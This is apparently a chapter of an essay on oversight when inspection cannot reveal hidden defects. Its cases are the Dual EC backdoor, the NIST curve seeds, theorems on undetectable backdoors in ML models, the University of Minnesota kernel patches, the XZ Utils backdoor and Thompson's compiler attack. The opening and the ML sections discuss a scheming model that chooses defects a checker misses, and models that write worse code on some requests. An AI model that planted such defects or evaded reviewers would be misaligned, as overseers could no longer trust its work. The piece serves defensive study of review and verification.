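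It is also the item that a scheming author can best exploit without tampering with the checker. Suppose, for illustration, that a statement rules out 90% of the defects that ordinary programmers introduce. The checker then misses 10% of an honest author's defects, which is better than most human review. A schemer who has read the statement will choose a defect it doesn't rule out, so the checker will miss it every time.

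## Cryptographic constants and model weights: when inspection shows nothing

To get past a proof checker, a defect has to be one that the formal statement doesn't rule out, but a rigged constant in a cryptographic standard may face no such obstacle. The constant is typically a number dozens of digits long that looks random, as it should. A reviewer can confirm only that it has the right length and satisfies the equations in the standard. A rigged constant passes these checks as easily as one chosen honestly, so after the review the overseer still has only what he already believed about the source to rely on.

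The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts other people's, supplied two sets of such constants to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the country's cryptographic standards. One set is used in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), and the other defines the elliptic curves used for many digital signatures on the web. Both sets drew suspicion for years, largely because they came from the NSA.

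### Dual EC

Computers gather a little true randomness from physical sources and use a fixed procedure, a pseudorandom number generator, to expand it into a long stream. Some of the stream is sent unencrypted, for example as one-time labels on messages, and some becomes secret keys. The generator is insecure if someone who sees the unencrypted part can predict the rest.

Dual EC uses an *elliptic curve*, a set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A rule for adding points lets us multiply a point by a whole number n, which means adding n copies of the point together. Computers can do this quickly even when n is enormous. Finding n from the original point and the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and on a well-chosen curve, solving it takes far too long to be practical.

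The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. In outline, each step computes

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(sP)

where x( ) is a point's horizontal coordinate. For any choice of P and Q on these curves, there is some number d with P = dQ. A person who knows d can take one block of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point sQ. She then multiplies it by d:

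d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, and with it she can calculate everything the generator produces from then on.

Calculating d from the points P and Q requires solving the discrete logarithm problem. But a designer who picked d first and used it to calculate one point from the other would already know d, and the points would look no different. This is an exception to the rule that once you know an output's content completely, knowing its source tells you nothing more. A suitable d exists however the designer chose Q, so the danger is that somebody may have kept d, not anything in Q itself.

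Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, brought this to public attention in 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They could not find out whether anyone held d for the official points, so they picked a random d, calculated a new Q from it, and used it instead of the official Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. They claimed that the generator's security depended on a single instance of the discrete logarithm problem, and that they did not know whether the designer already had the answer. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

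Schneier criticized the Dual EC random-number generator in *Wired*, but NIST kept it. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes NIST's letter to him, in which the agency said it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers that would make the generator's output predictable. That lack of evidence does little to show that nobody had them, because a designer who kept the numbers would have left no trace of them in the standard.

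Evidence about the history of the points existed, but it was private. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST had asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key, and anyone who had that private key could calculate d. He added that Q could also have been generated by a standard public method, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA's explanation was that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for users who wanted to make their own points, but recommended against it and denied government certification to products that did so. NIST later acknowledged in a set of slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that as far as it knew, nobody had ever used this option.

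In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That month NIST's *Supplemental ITL Bulletin for September 2013* (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual EC, and conceded that the standard had never described where its points came from. NIST (2014) then dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and kept the other three generators. NIST later made the removal final in a formal revision.

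Nobody has published d. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and that others had been free to choose different points. He added that no critic had shown the attack working in real life, even with points the critic had generated. But a month earlier, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) had put their own points into several widely used security libraries and decrypted the resulting web traffic. They noted that the risk from the official points depends on the probability that whoever created them is an attacker. Experiments on the generator could not have determined that probability.

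Reviewing content alone did find other faults. By 2006 academic cryptographers had shown that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and the generator was already known to be very slow. The obvious way to stop attacks that exploited the bias was to release far fewer bits at each step. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this change would also have closed the backdoor, before anyone had publicly suggested there was one.

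### The seeds of the NIST curves

The suspicion about the curves concerned the number b in the equation above. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that the curve is secure, as far as anyone knows, for nearly all values of b, but that someone could in principle engineer a value that weakens the encryption. To guard against this, the standard derives b by applying a hash function to a published 160-bit number, the *seed*. The hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the NSA could not have picked a convenient b and worked back to a seed. It could, however, have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

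NIST adopted the curves in 2000, and the NSA did not explain the seeds. After the Dual EC revelations, Daniel Bernstein, a critic of that generator and the designer of a competing curve, asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but had forgotten its exact wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the sentences.

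On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal version of Claude had traced the seeds not to sentences but to an ordinary random number function that programmers used for simulations and games in the 1990s. Owen (2026) summarizes the search in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Claude guessed that the seeds might be consecutive outputs of such a function, found statistical signs of this in some of them, and ran the function backward to its starting values, which were clock readings in seconds since 1970.

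In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The procedure starts the generator from the clock, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects candidates that do not give a valid curve. The seed of P-256, the best known of the curves, is candidate number 1,842 in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. Coincidence is extremely unlikely because the generator has only 48 bits of internal state. It can produce at most 2^48 of the 2^160 possible seeds, so a seed produced another way would have less than one chance in 10^33 of being among them.

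Even if the procedure looks honest, someone at the NSA could have tried many clock readings and kept a favorite. Valsorda therefore counts the options such a person had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could use any of them, and any of the first 16 usable candidates from each, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to rig the seeds that would have exploited 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. If only one curve in 2^70 were weak, a search through a billion curves would have about one chance in a trillion of finding any.

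Cook's conclusion that the finding shows the curves were not seeded with a backdoor is slightly too strong, because a billion tries would probably find a weak curve if one in a hundred million were weak. But the more common a weakness is, the harder it is to believe that public researchers have missed it for more than 25 years. The procedure as Valsorda reconstructed it yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain. In the P-256 run, candidate 876 would also have worked but was passed over, and nobody knows why. His allowance of 16 candidates more than covers such skips. The finding has no bearing on any weakness that all elliptic curves might share, since an innocently chosen curve would have it too.

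Suspicion of the NSA, the source in both cases, was a good reason to investigate both, but it could not settle either. The evidence that helped most was about how the values were generated. With Dual EC, the agency had blocked the procedure that would have kept it from learning d. The seeds came from a procedure that left the agency very little room to cheat. Anyone can now rerun that procedure, so it hardly matters that the NSA ran it first.

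Solinas appears to have been honest, and he was about as well placed as anyone to know the origin, yet his account of it was wrong. People spent years looking for a joke because of what he said. An overseer who relies on testimony about origin has to allow for bad memory as well as lying.

Before any of this came out, an overseer had to decide without the facts, and Dual EC was much easier to reject than the curves. The same standard offered three faster generators, so even a small suspicion was reason enough to reject Dual EC. Replacing the curves in deployed systems would have been expensive, and their suspected weakness was hypothetical, whereas Shumow and Ferguson had shown exactly how a Dual EC backdoor would work.

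### Constants from a public rule

The usual remedy is to derive constants from a public rule that anyone can rerun and that nobody could plausibly have rigged. Cryptographers call the results "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". The Brainpool curves of 2005, for example, took their seeds from the digits of π and e. Dual EC's designers could have hashed a fixed phrase to get Q, so that some d would still have existed but nobody would have known it.

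A hash alone is not enough, as the NIST curves show. Their seeds were public and anyone could repeat the step from seed to curve, but the seeds looked arbitrary for a quarter of a century. Even a rule based on π leaves its designer some freedom, because the designer chooses the mathematical constant, the number of digits, the hash function and what to do if the first result is unsuitable. Ten decisions with four reasonable options each give about a million possible rules, or 20 bits of freedom. That is less than the NSA had with its clock, but readers cannot tell from the published rule how many others the designer tried. A designer can remove most of this freedom by announcing the rule before anyone can calculate its result, or by using random numbers that several mutually suspicious parties generate together.

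### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set by training and determine how the model responds. Someone who has the file can read every weight and still learn little about how the model will behave in untested situations. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some models, like Dual EC, can contain a backdoor that an overseer cannot detect by inspection.

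They consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loan applications. The model scores well on the customer's tests, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let T be any test that runs in a time polynomial in n, where n is roughly the length of the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such T, the difference

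| P(T flags the model, given an honest model) − P(T flags the model, given a backdoored model) |

shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every k. When the two probabilities are practically equal, a pass tells the customer nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

One of the two main theorems applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Its guarantee holds only against a customer who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't read the weights. Even if she could also query an honest version of the model, she could not feasibly find an input on which it differs from the backdoored one. Someone who opened the model file might notice the extra machinery.

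The other theorem holds even if the customer can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company trains the model on the right data by the right procedure and tampers only with these random numbers. Like Q, they look just as they should, but the company may know something about them that nobody else can work out. The main version of the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A variant for another simple network relies on a different hardness assumption.

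Both theorems rest on assumptions, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 threatens neither. They require only that polynomial-time tests fail, and the new 3-SAT algorithm, though faster than anyone expected, takes much longer than polynomial time. It doesn't make the lattice problems faster to solve either, because writing one as a 3-SAT problem takes so many variables that the gain disappears. A practical algorithm for all of 3-SAT would threaten both theorems, but whether P equals NP remains open. Breaking one signature scheme would not undo the first theorem, because the company could use any other scheme that was still secure.

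The theorems prove much less about present language models. The stronger theorem covers shallow classifiers with a random first layer, whereas language models have many layers of trained weights and produce text. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the idea to deeper networks and language models, but under further assumptions, including a form of program scrambling that requires far too much computation for models of realistic size. The proofs also concern what happens as keys grow longer, and do not rule out a good test for a particular model.

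More importantly for an overseer worried about scheming, someone has to deliberately hide each of these backdoors with cryptography. A scheming model would have acquired its aims in training, and no theorem shows that ordinary training hides anything so well. Researchers have already compared models' code and found that some models write worse code on certain requests. The theorems do rule out, if their assumptions hold, an efficient test that could clear any model of any backdoor, whoever trained it.

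### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An overseer may not need such a certificate. Releasing fewer bits from Dual EC would have disabled its backdoor, whether or not anyone knew the backdoor existed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves that a similar defense is possible for certain trained models.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, with arithmetic modulo a prime. Suppose the model is right on 99% of inputs, but an attacker may have chosen the other 1%, and the overseer wants f(x) for an x that the attacker may have prepared. She does not ask the model about x. She picks a random r, asks for the answers at x + r and at r, and subtracts:

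f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a random input, so the attacker gains nothing by preparing x. Each answer is wrong with probability 1%, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If she repeats this with 15 different values of r and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below one in a billion. She can therefore rely on the result without ever finding out whether the model had a backdoor.

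The published results extend this to functions that are only approximately linear or polynomial, and to another class with a different simple structure. The methods need no access to the weights. Their guarantees depend on the task rather than on the model, so a dishonest supplier cannot undermine them. This dependence also limits the methods, because the overseer must know that the correct answers have the required structure. The model must also be accurate on typical inputs. Nobody knows of such a structure for writing a secure program or summarizing a contract, so an overseer cannot, for example, add a random string to a request for code and then subtract its effect from the reply.

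For most models, then, the customer has to control the training process instead. The 2022 paper discusses having the company prove that it trained the model correctly. The paper's stronger backdoor needs only doctored random numbers, so the customer would also have to supply those numbers herself or generate them jointly with parties who are unlikely to all be dishonest. This is the public-rule remedy again, but it is harder to apply to a model than to a curve. Proving that a long computation was correct takes much more work than the computation itself, and a customer who hires a company for its expertise will probably let it choose the data and the training method too.

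Verified training would protect her against a company that departs from the agreed procedure. It would not protect her if the company followed the procedure with genuinely random numbers and still produced a scheming model, because there would be no tampering to find.

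## Linux and XZ Utils: accepted code reviewed again after its authors were exposed

Twice in recent years, programmers went back over unchanged code that they had already reviewed and accepted, because they had learned something new about the people who sent it. They did so even though source code is easier to read than a constant or a file of weights, and a clean review of it should therefore leave less doubt.

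### The University of Minnesota patches

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and about 2,000 people contribute to each release. A contributor emails a *patch*, or proposed change, and a maintainer of that part of the kernel reviews it. If the maintainer accepts it, the patch becomes a *commit*, an entry in the project's permanent history.

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent the kernel developers patches with deliberate bugs to test the review process. They called these "hypocrite commits" and wrote a paper about the results. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, a Slashdot post by destinyland, reproduces an account from LWN, a news site that follows the kernel closely. Five patches came from two invented accounts. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to contain a bug, but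 the researchers made a mistake and the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers rejected them all, though not always because they had noticed the bugs.

The following April, another developer at the university posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental bug-finding tool, and kernel developers suspected that the earlier experiment was still running. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, banned the university from contributing. He also called for everything the group had sent to be removed until someone had checked it again, and he posted 190 reverts, each undoing an earlier change. His suspicion was understandable but wrong, because the developer had sent the patch in good faith.

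The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board took over the investigation. One of its members, Kees Cook (2021), wrote on April 22 that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to have been made in good faith, but that the board was still checking them. Two weeks later, the board published its findings on 435 commits, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reprinted the breakdown.

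| What the board found | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and in need of a fix | 39 | 9.0% |
| Already fixed by a later commit | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Withdrawn at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

Reviewing the accepted code again took a lot of work. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the security specialist David A. Wheeler pointed out that the board had thanked 85 developers for their help. Tom's Hardware later reported, in *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*, that Kroah-Hartman had reverted 37 patches and replaced them with correct fixes.

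As far as anyone knows, none of the 435 commits contained a planted defect. Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota confirmed to Kees Cook that the experiment had only four patches, one of them valid, and that everything the university sent before August 9, 2020 was an honest attempt to fix bugs. The three bad patches had come from accounts with no visible connection to the university. Selecting commits by university affiliation therefore singled out hundreds of well-meant commits and missed the accounts that had sent the planted bugs. For this reason, one developer complained on the Linux kernel mailing list that the 190 reverts were "nothing more than collateral damage".

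Even the list of honest contributors was incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) identified an address the board had missed, a Gmail account that a visiting student had used to send four patches. Maintainers accepted none of them. False identities take almost no effort to create, and an AI agent has since used them too.

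Re-reviewing the commits was the only way to avoid taking the researchers' word for which patches were bad. The kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) asked at the time why everyone was doing extra work over three known-bad patches that the researchers had already listed. But the researchers had just deceived the maintainers, and nobody else could say whether their list was complete.

### Whether 15% is a lot

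The 39 commits that needed a fix and the 25 that others had already fixed make 64 faulty commits, or 14.7% of the total. Whether that is too many, as a reader of the Tom's Hardware story thought, depends on how often everyone else's commits are faulty.

Kernel developers' bug-fix records allow a rough estimate of how many commits are faulty. When developers fix a bug, they are supposed to add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced it. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, used these lines to count the commits in each release that later turned out to be faulty. His figures, in LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, range from 778 to 911 per release for 4.15 to 5.8, which came out between 2018 and 2020. *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025) lists 13,089 commits for a recent release. If the older releases were about that size, 6% to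 7% of their commits were faulty.

The figure is similar for bug fixes alone. *Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found 3,706 kernel fixes from 2012 to 2022 that themselves needed fixing. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) describes a collection of 76,046 bug-fixing commits from nearly the same years, so the share is about 5%. Wu's dissertation, *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem Through Automated Seed Generation* (2025), puts the share of incorrect kernel patches at about 6%.

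All of these rates count only faults that somebody came across in the ordinary course of work. The comparable figure for Minnesota is 5.7%, or the 25 of 435 commits that others had already fixed, which is unremarkable. The other 39 faulty commits went unnoticed until 85 people looked for them. Nobody has searched 435 randomly chosen commits in the same way, but such a search would probably find many faults too. By late 2022, developers had made 355 fixes to kernel code that was already in place in April 2005, and less than three years later the count was 657.

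*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, an older study by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, comes closer to a thorough search. It examined samples of fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Minnesota's 14.7% is just below that range. The comparison is loose, because the Minnesota commits were more varied and many of their faults may never have affected anyone. Even with a perfect baseline, a sample of 435 commits gives the university's rate only to within about three percentage points.

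A rate somewhat above average would not have been evidence of malice either. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) measures each author's commitment to the kernel as the number of commits multiplied by the number of days over which the author made them. Authors who made faulty commits scored significantly lower than authors in general. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. Students who run experimental tools over unfamiliar code will often fit both descriptions. Their inexperience is a good reason for a maintainer to read their patches more carefully, whether or not anyone at the university had run the experiment.

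A fault's appearance also doesn't reveal whether someone planted it. Wu and colleagues describe a patch that fixed a minor bug, in which the kernel failed to release some memory, but allowed the kernel to release the same memory twice. This more dangerous flaw stayed in the kernel for almost two months. They give no sign that anyone intended it, but if the same patch had come from one of the invented accounts, it would have looked like a typical hypocrite commit.

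LWN, quoted in Tildes' *an update on the umn affair*, remarked that ordinary developers insert so many bugs that malicious ones hardly need to add more. This is a good point about attackers who will settle for any flaw they can find. It applies less well to an attacker who wants access that nobody else can use, because honest developers are unlikely to create that by accident.

The 349 commits that passed the second review might still contain some faults. Wu and colleagues spent about 1,080 hours working out what was wrong with 182 incorrect patches, or nearly six hours each. At that pace, reviewing the 435 commits would have taken about 2,600 hours, or 31 hours for each of the 85 developers. The developers finished in roughly two weeks, alongside their other work. Checking a commit is easier than diagnosing a subtle failure, so they didn't need six hours for each one, but they must have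 spent far less than that on most of them.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a small set of compression programs and a library that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for years when a contributor called Jia Tan began sending him patches in 2021. Tan did useful work and later became co-maintainer, with the power to publish releases. On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor. He had found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines.

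The first evidence therefore came from how the program behaved. Until then, the code's origin had counted in its favour, because Tan had done more than two years of public work. After Freund's report, everyone who used XZ had to ask what else Tan had done. Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind the name.

Collin reviewed the project's history commit by commit. He posted a first version of his notes on the project's site, Tukaani, in mid-April and finished them on May 29, the day he released clean versions of the software. The notes cover commits from December 2022 to March 2024 and have well over a hundred entries, many of which cover several commits. Most entries contain little more than "OK".

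Some of the commits contained ordinary bugs. A January 2023 change to a rarely used option broke something that nobody repaired until November, and that repair was slightly wrong and needed another. An April 2023 change was "broken" because of a copying error. One test leaked memory. Collin also complains about things unrelated to security, such as needlessly complicated code and additions to the library that Tan kept insisting on until Collin gave in.

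The notes list eight commits between January and March 2024 as part of the backdoor. Collin gives the same number elsewhere, where he explains that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits. A ninth hostile commit, from February 2024, disabled XZ's use of Landlock, a *sandbox* built into Linux that restricts what a program can do if an attacker takes it over. The commit added a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build script that tests whether Landlock is available. This made the test fail every time, so XZ was built without the sandbox and no error appeared.

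Collin called his repair "Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check". He was almost certainly right that it was sabotage, but the stray full stop that disabled the check could also have been a typing mistake. In commits from January 2024, he found a mistake in another check, which affected whether the build left out a table of numbers, and he called that one "an odd typo". The two mistakes look equally innocent, but they disabled different things, and the reader of the February one knows that its author was planting a backdoor that month. A maintainer who found the same full stop in a stranger's patch would have deleted it and thought no more about it.

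Another example is harder to judge. At Collin's request, Tan had written a faster version of the decompression code, which checks that enough input remains only once in each round of its main loop. Tan's version checked for 20 bytes where the code could need 21, and Collin corrected this before the code went in. Programmers often make off-by-one errors like this, but such errors can also lead a program to read past the end of its input. Collin lists the correction among his "small edits" and doesn't speculate about it.

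Because Collin had worked with Tan, he could also clear commits that alarmed outsiders. He gave mundane explanations for the recorded time zones that people had pored over, such as one developer recording a commit in the other's name with permission. Others were suspicious of a change that shortened the project's instructions for reporting security problems, but Collin had asked Tan to simplify similar forms and thought the change was reasonable. In both cases, knowing more about a commit's origin made it less suspicious, even though its author was by then a known attacker.

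Collin is open about most of the review's limits. He did not review the .github directory, which holds the project's settings for the GitHub website. His notes omit trivial commits, such as typo fixes in comments. When a series of commits moved the same code several times, he sometimes checked only the final result. Older versions of XZ receive copies of changes from the main line of development, so he confirmed that the copies were faithful and then reviewed only the main line. He checked translations separately. He was also not an independent reviewer, since he had approved some of this code the first time and had written parts of it himself.

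Tan had also contributed to other projects. In 2021 he sent a small change to libarchive, a library that reads and writes archive files. It replaced a function that filtered unusual characters out of a printed warning with one that didn't. The maintainers accepted the change, then reverted it in 2024 after Tan was exposed. Packagers for the programming language Julia rebuilt their copy of XZ without Tan's commits.

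### What a signature proves

Tan signed the release files for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The signer of a file uses a private key to compute a digital signature from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the file. The check fails if even one character of the file changes on its way to the user. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key approved exactly this file.

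The signatures on the two backdoored releases were valid. A user who checked them would have learned, correctly, that the files came from Jia Tan, a maintainer of the project. The check protects against a corrupted download site or an intruder on the network, but this attack involved neither. A signature shows that the signer had a particular key, but not who the signer is or what they intended.

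Signatures became more useful after the exposure because Collin could use them to identify which files to check. He listed the earlier releases that Tan had created and signed, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious in them. He could also assure users that he had created every release file bearing his signature. This included the files for 5.2.11 and 5.4.2, although Tan had signed the version tags for those releases in the project's history. The individual commits were unsigned, so Collin could say only that he had seen no sign of anyone forging an author's name. The kernel maintainers in 2021 had no comparable way to trace the planted patches, which came from throwaway accounts.

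The signatures did not reliably show who had written the code. Collin had written almost all of one large file that went in under Tan's name. Another commit was recorded as Collin's because he had done much of the work, although Tan had prepared it. Deleting everything under Tan's name would therefore have removed some of Collin's code and left some of Tan's in place.

### Reproducible builds

Most people who use XZ have never seen its source code. They install a *binary*, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Reviewing the source helps someone understand the binary only if the binary was compiled from that source, and users usually have to trust the distributor that it was.

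A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Suppose ten organizations build a program independently and publish short fingerprints of the results. If all ten match, an attacker could have inserted something during the build only by corrupting all ten builds in the same way. The user then has no reason to care which of the ten supplied her copy. Machine-checked proofs offer a similar benefit, because anyone can rerun the check instead of trusting someone else's.

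Small differences make it harder to check a release by regenerating its files, as Collin found with Tan's older releases. He got identical copies of the translation files, but for two of the releases, people with a newer version of the translation software would have had to add a particular option. He couldn't reproduce the PDF manuals exactly, because they contain the time of their creation and vary with the version of the tools. He could say only that they looked normal and that their sizes differed by a few bytes. In release 5.4.5, the file permissions and ownership details were wrong. Collin had noticed this before the release and asked about it, and he let the release go ahead after comparing its contents with a copy he had made himself.

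Reproducible builds would not have exposed the XZ backdoor on their own. Two honest distributors who built the same package from the official release file would have produced identical binaries, both with the backdoor. Comparing the release file with the project's public history would have been a more relevant check, because part of what the backdoor needed was in the release files but never in the repository. Collin made that comparison for the earlier releases and accounted for every difference.

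### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Even if ten builders agree, they may all be using the same compiler. Thompson's 1984 lecture is mainly about this problem, and in it he advises trusting only code you have written yourself.

C compilers are usually written in C, so building a new one requires an existing one. Thompson described two additions to such a compiler. The first detects when the compiler is compiling the program that checks passwords at login, and makes that program also accept a password known to Thompson. The second detects when the compiler is compiling its own source code, and inserts both additions into the new compiler. He would build this altered compiler once, install it as the official one, and then delete both additions from the source.

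From then on, reviewers will find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler, however carefully they read it, because the source is clean. But every login program they build accepts the extra password, and every compiler they build contains both additions. Reproducible builds don't help, since everyone who uses the official compiler gets the same result.

Thompson's example is consistent with the principle that an output's source tells an overseer nothing more once its content is fully known. The machine runs the binary, so the binary is part of the content, and a person who could read and understand all of it would find the code the compiler added. Few people can do that for a program as large as a compiler. Thompson showed that even a perfect review of the source code can miss the added code, so the overseer still depends on whoever supplied the compiler.

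Wheeler, who had counted the reviewers in the Minnesota affair, published an answer to Thompson in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method needs a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its binary and T the second compiler. Let c(X, s) be the binary that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler can rebuild itself exactly, so A = c(A, s).

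1. She compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, which gives c(T, s). This new binary differs from A, because T translates code in its own way. But it should behave as the source s describes.
2. She uses the new binary to compile the same source again, which gives c(c(T, s), s).
3. She compares the result with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, then A and c(T, s) are two versions of the same compiler. They may run at different speeds, but given the same input they must produce the same output. So

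c(c(T, s), s) = c(A, s) = A

If A contains Thompson's additions, the binary on the left will lack them, because they are not in s and T is not expected to add them. The comparison then fails, and the owner knows that something in A did not come from its source.

The second compiler can be slow, buggy or even backdoored, as long as these flaws don't affect how it compiles this source. The suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. Another was a small compiler with a deliberate corruption, which the comparison exposed.

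The owner still has to trust something about origin, but much less than before, because she only needs to believe that two suppliers have not planted the same trap, rather than that one supplier is honest. If she estimates a one in 100 chance that each compiler contains a trap, and nobody could have tampered with both, the chance that both contain one is one in 10,000, and the two traps would also have to match. She can repeat the test with a third compiler if she is still worried. If one company wrote both compilers, or the same attacker had access to both, the second compiler adds little assurance.

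A successful comparison shows only that the binary matches the source. If someone had written Thompson's additions openly into the source and no reviewer had noticed, both sides of the comparison would contain them and the test would pass. Reproducible builds and Wheeler's method let people rely on a review of the source, but they can't make up for a bad review.

### Reverting everything or reviewing it again

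An overseer who loses confidence in a source can remove everything it contributed or check it all again. One commenter on the LWN report wanted maintainers to revert anything suspicious at once, "even by association", until someone had cleared it. Another replied that you can't blindly revert 400 patches. According to LWN, almost all of the Minnesota patches addressed a real problem, if often an obscure one. Reverting them all would have removed 39 faults but brought back many of the bugs that the 349 correct commits had fixed.

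The suspect code stayed in the kernel while Kroah-Hartman's 190 reverts went through review. A participant on the mailing list explained that each revert would get the usual review, and that maintainers could either drop it or accept it and restore the original patch later. Nobody planned to include the reverts in the upcoming release. If anyone had found a planted defect early on, leaving the rest of the suspect code in place would have been much harder to defend.

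The decision was easy for libarchive, because Tan had contributed only a few lines that the project could do without. It was harder for XZ, where Joey Hess, a longtime Debian developer, counted at least 750 commits or other contributions by Tan. Hess asked Debian to return to a version from before Tan's involvement, arguing that any given commit by a known malicious author was almost certainly worth less than the risk of an unnoticed subtle change. But he acknowledged that someone would then have to put back the security fixes that other people had made since. Debian went back only to version 5.4.5, which still contained most of Tan's work. Collin kept the good commits, removed the backdoor, and dropped an optional feature, which meant he didn't have to judge several other commits.

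Numbers make Hess's argument easier to assess. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a planted defect does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and that a typical commit does about as much good as fixing one ordinary defect. Reverting a commit is then better if the chance that it contains a planted defect is above one in 1,000.

Nine hostile commits out of 750 is 12 in 1,000, so before any re-review Hess was right by a wide margin. A re-review removes the hostile commits it finds, and the question becomes how many it missed. If it misses a share m of them and has found nine, then about

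9 × m / (1 − m)

are still there. A reviewer who misses one in five would leave about 2.25 hostile commits among the other 741, or three in 1,000, and reverting would still be better. Keeping the code makes sense only if the reviewer misses fewer than about one in 13.

Collin may well have done a good job of that, since he knew the code better than anyone and knew by then what he was looking for. The calculation also weights all of Tan's commits equally, though they were not equally risky. All nine hostile ones date from the last three months. Before that, Tan needed Collin's trust, and the discovery of a planted defect would have ended the operation. Version 5.4.5 came out in November 2023, before the first of the nine, so Debian's compromise removed the commits from the most dangerous period and kept most of the useful work. But an attacker with several plans might have started one earlier,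 and Hess's proposal would have covered that case too.

The same reasoning supports both Kroah-Hartman's first demand and what the Linux maintainers eventually did. Suppose that in April 2021 he expected one planted defect among the 435 commits. That rate, about 2.3 per 1,000 commits, was high enough to justify reverting them all. If the re-review would have missed one planted defect in five, then after it found none he should have expected only 0.2 of a defect. That is about 0.5 per 1,000 commits, low enough to justify keeping the commits.

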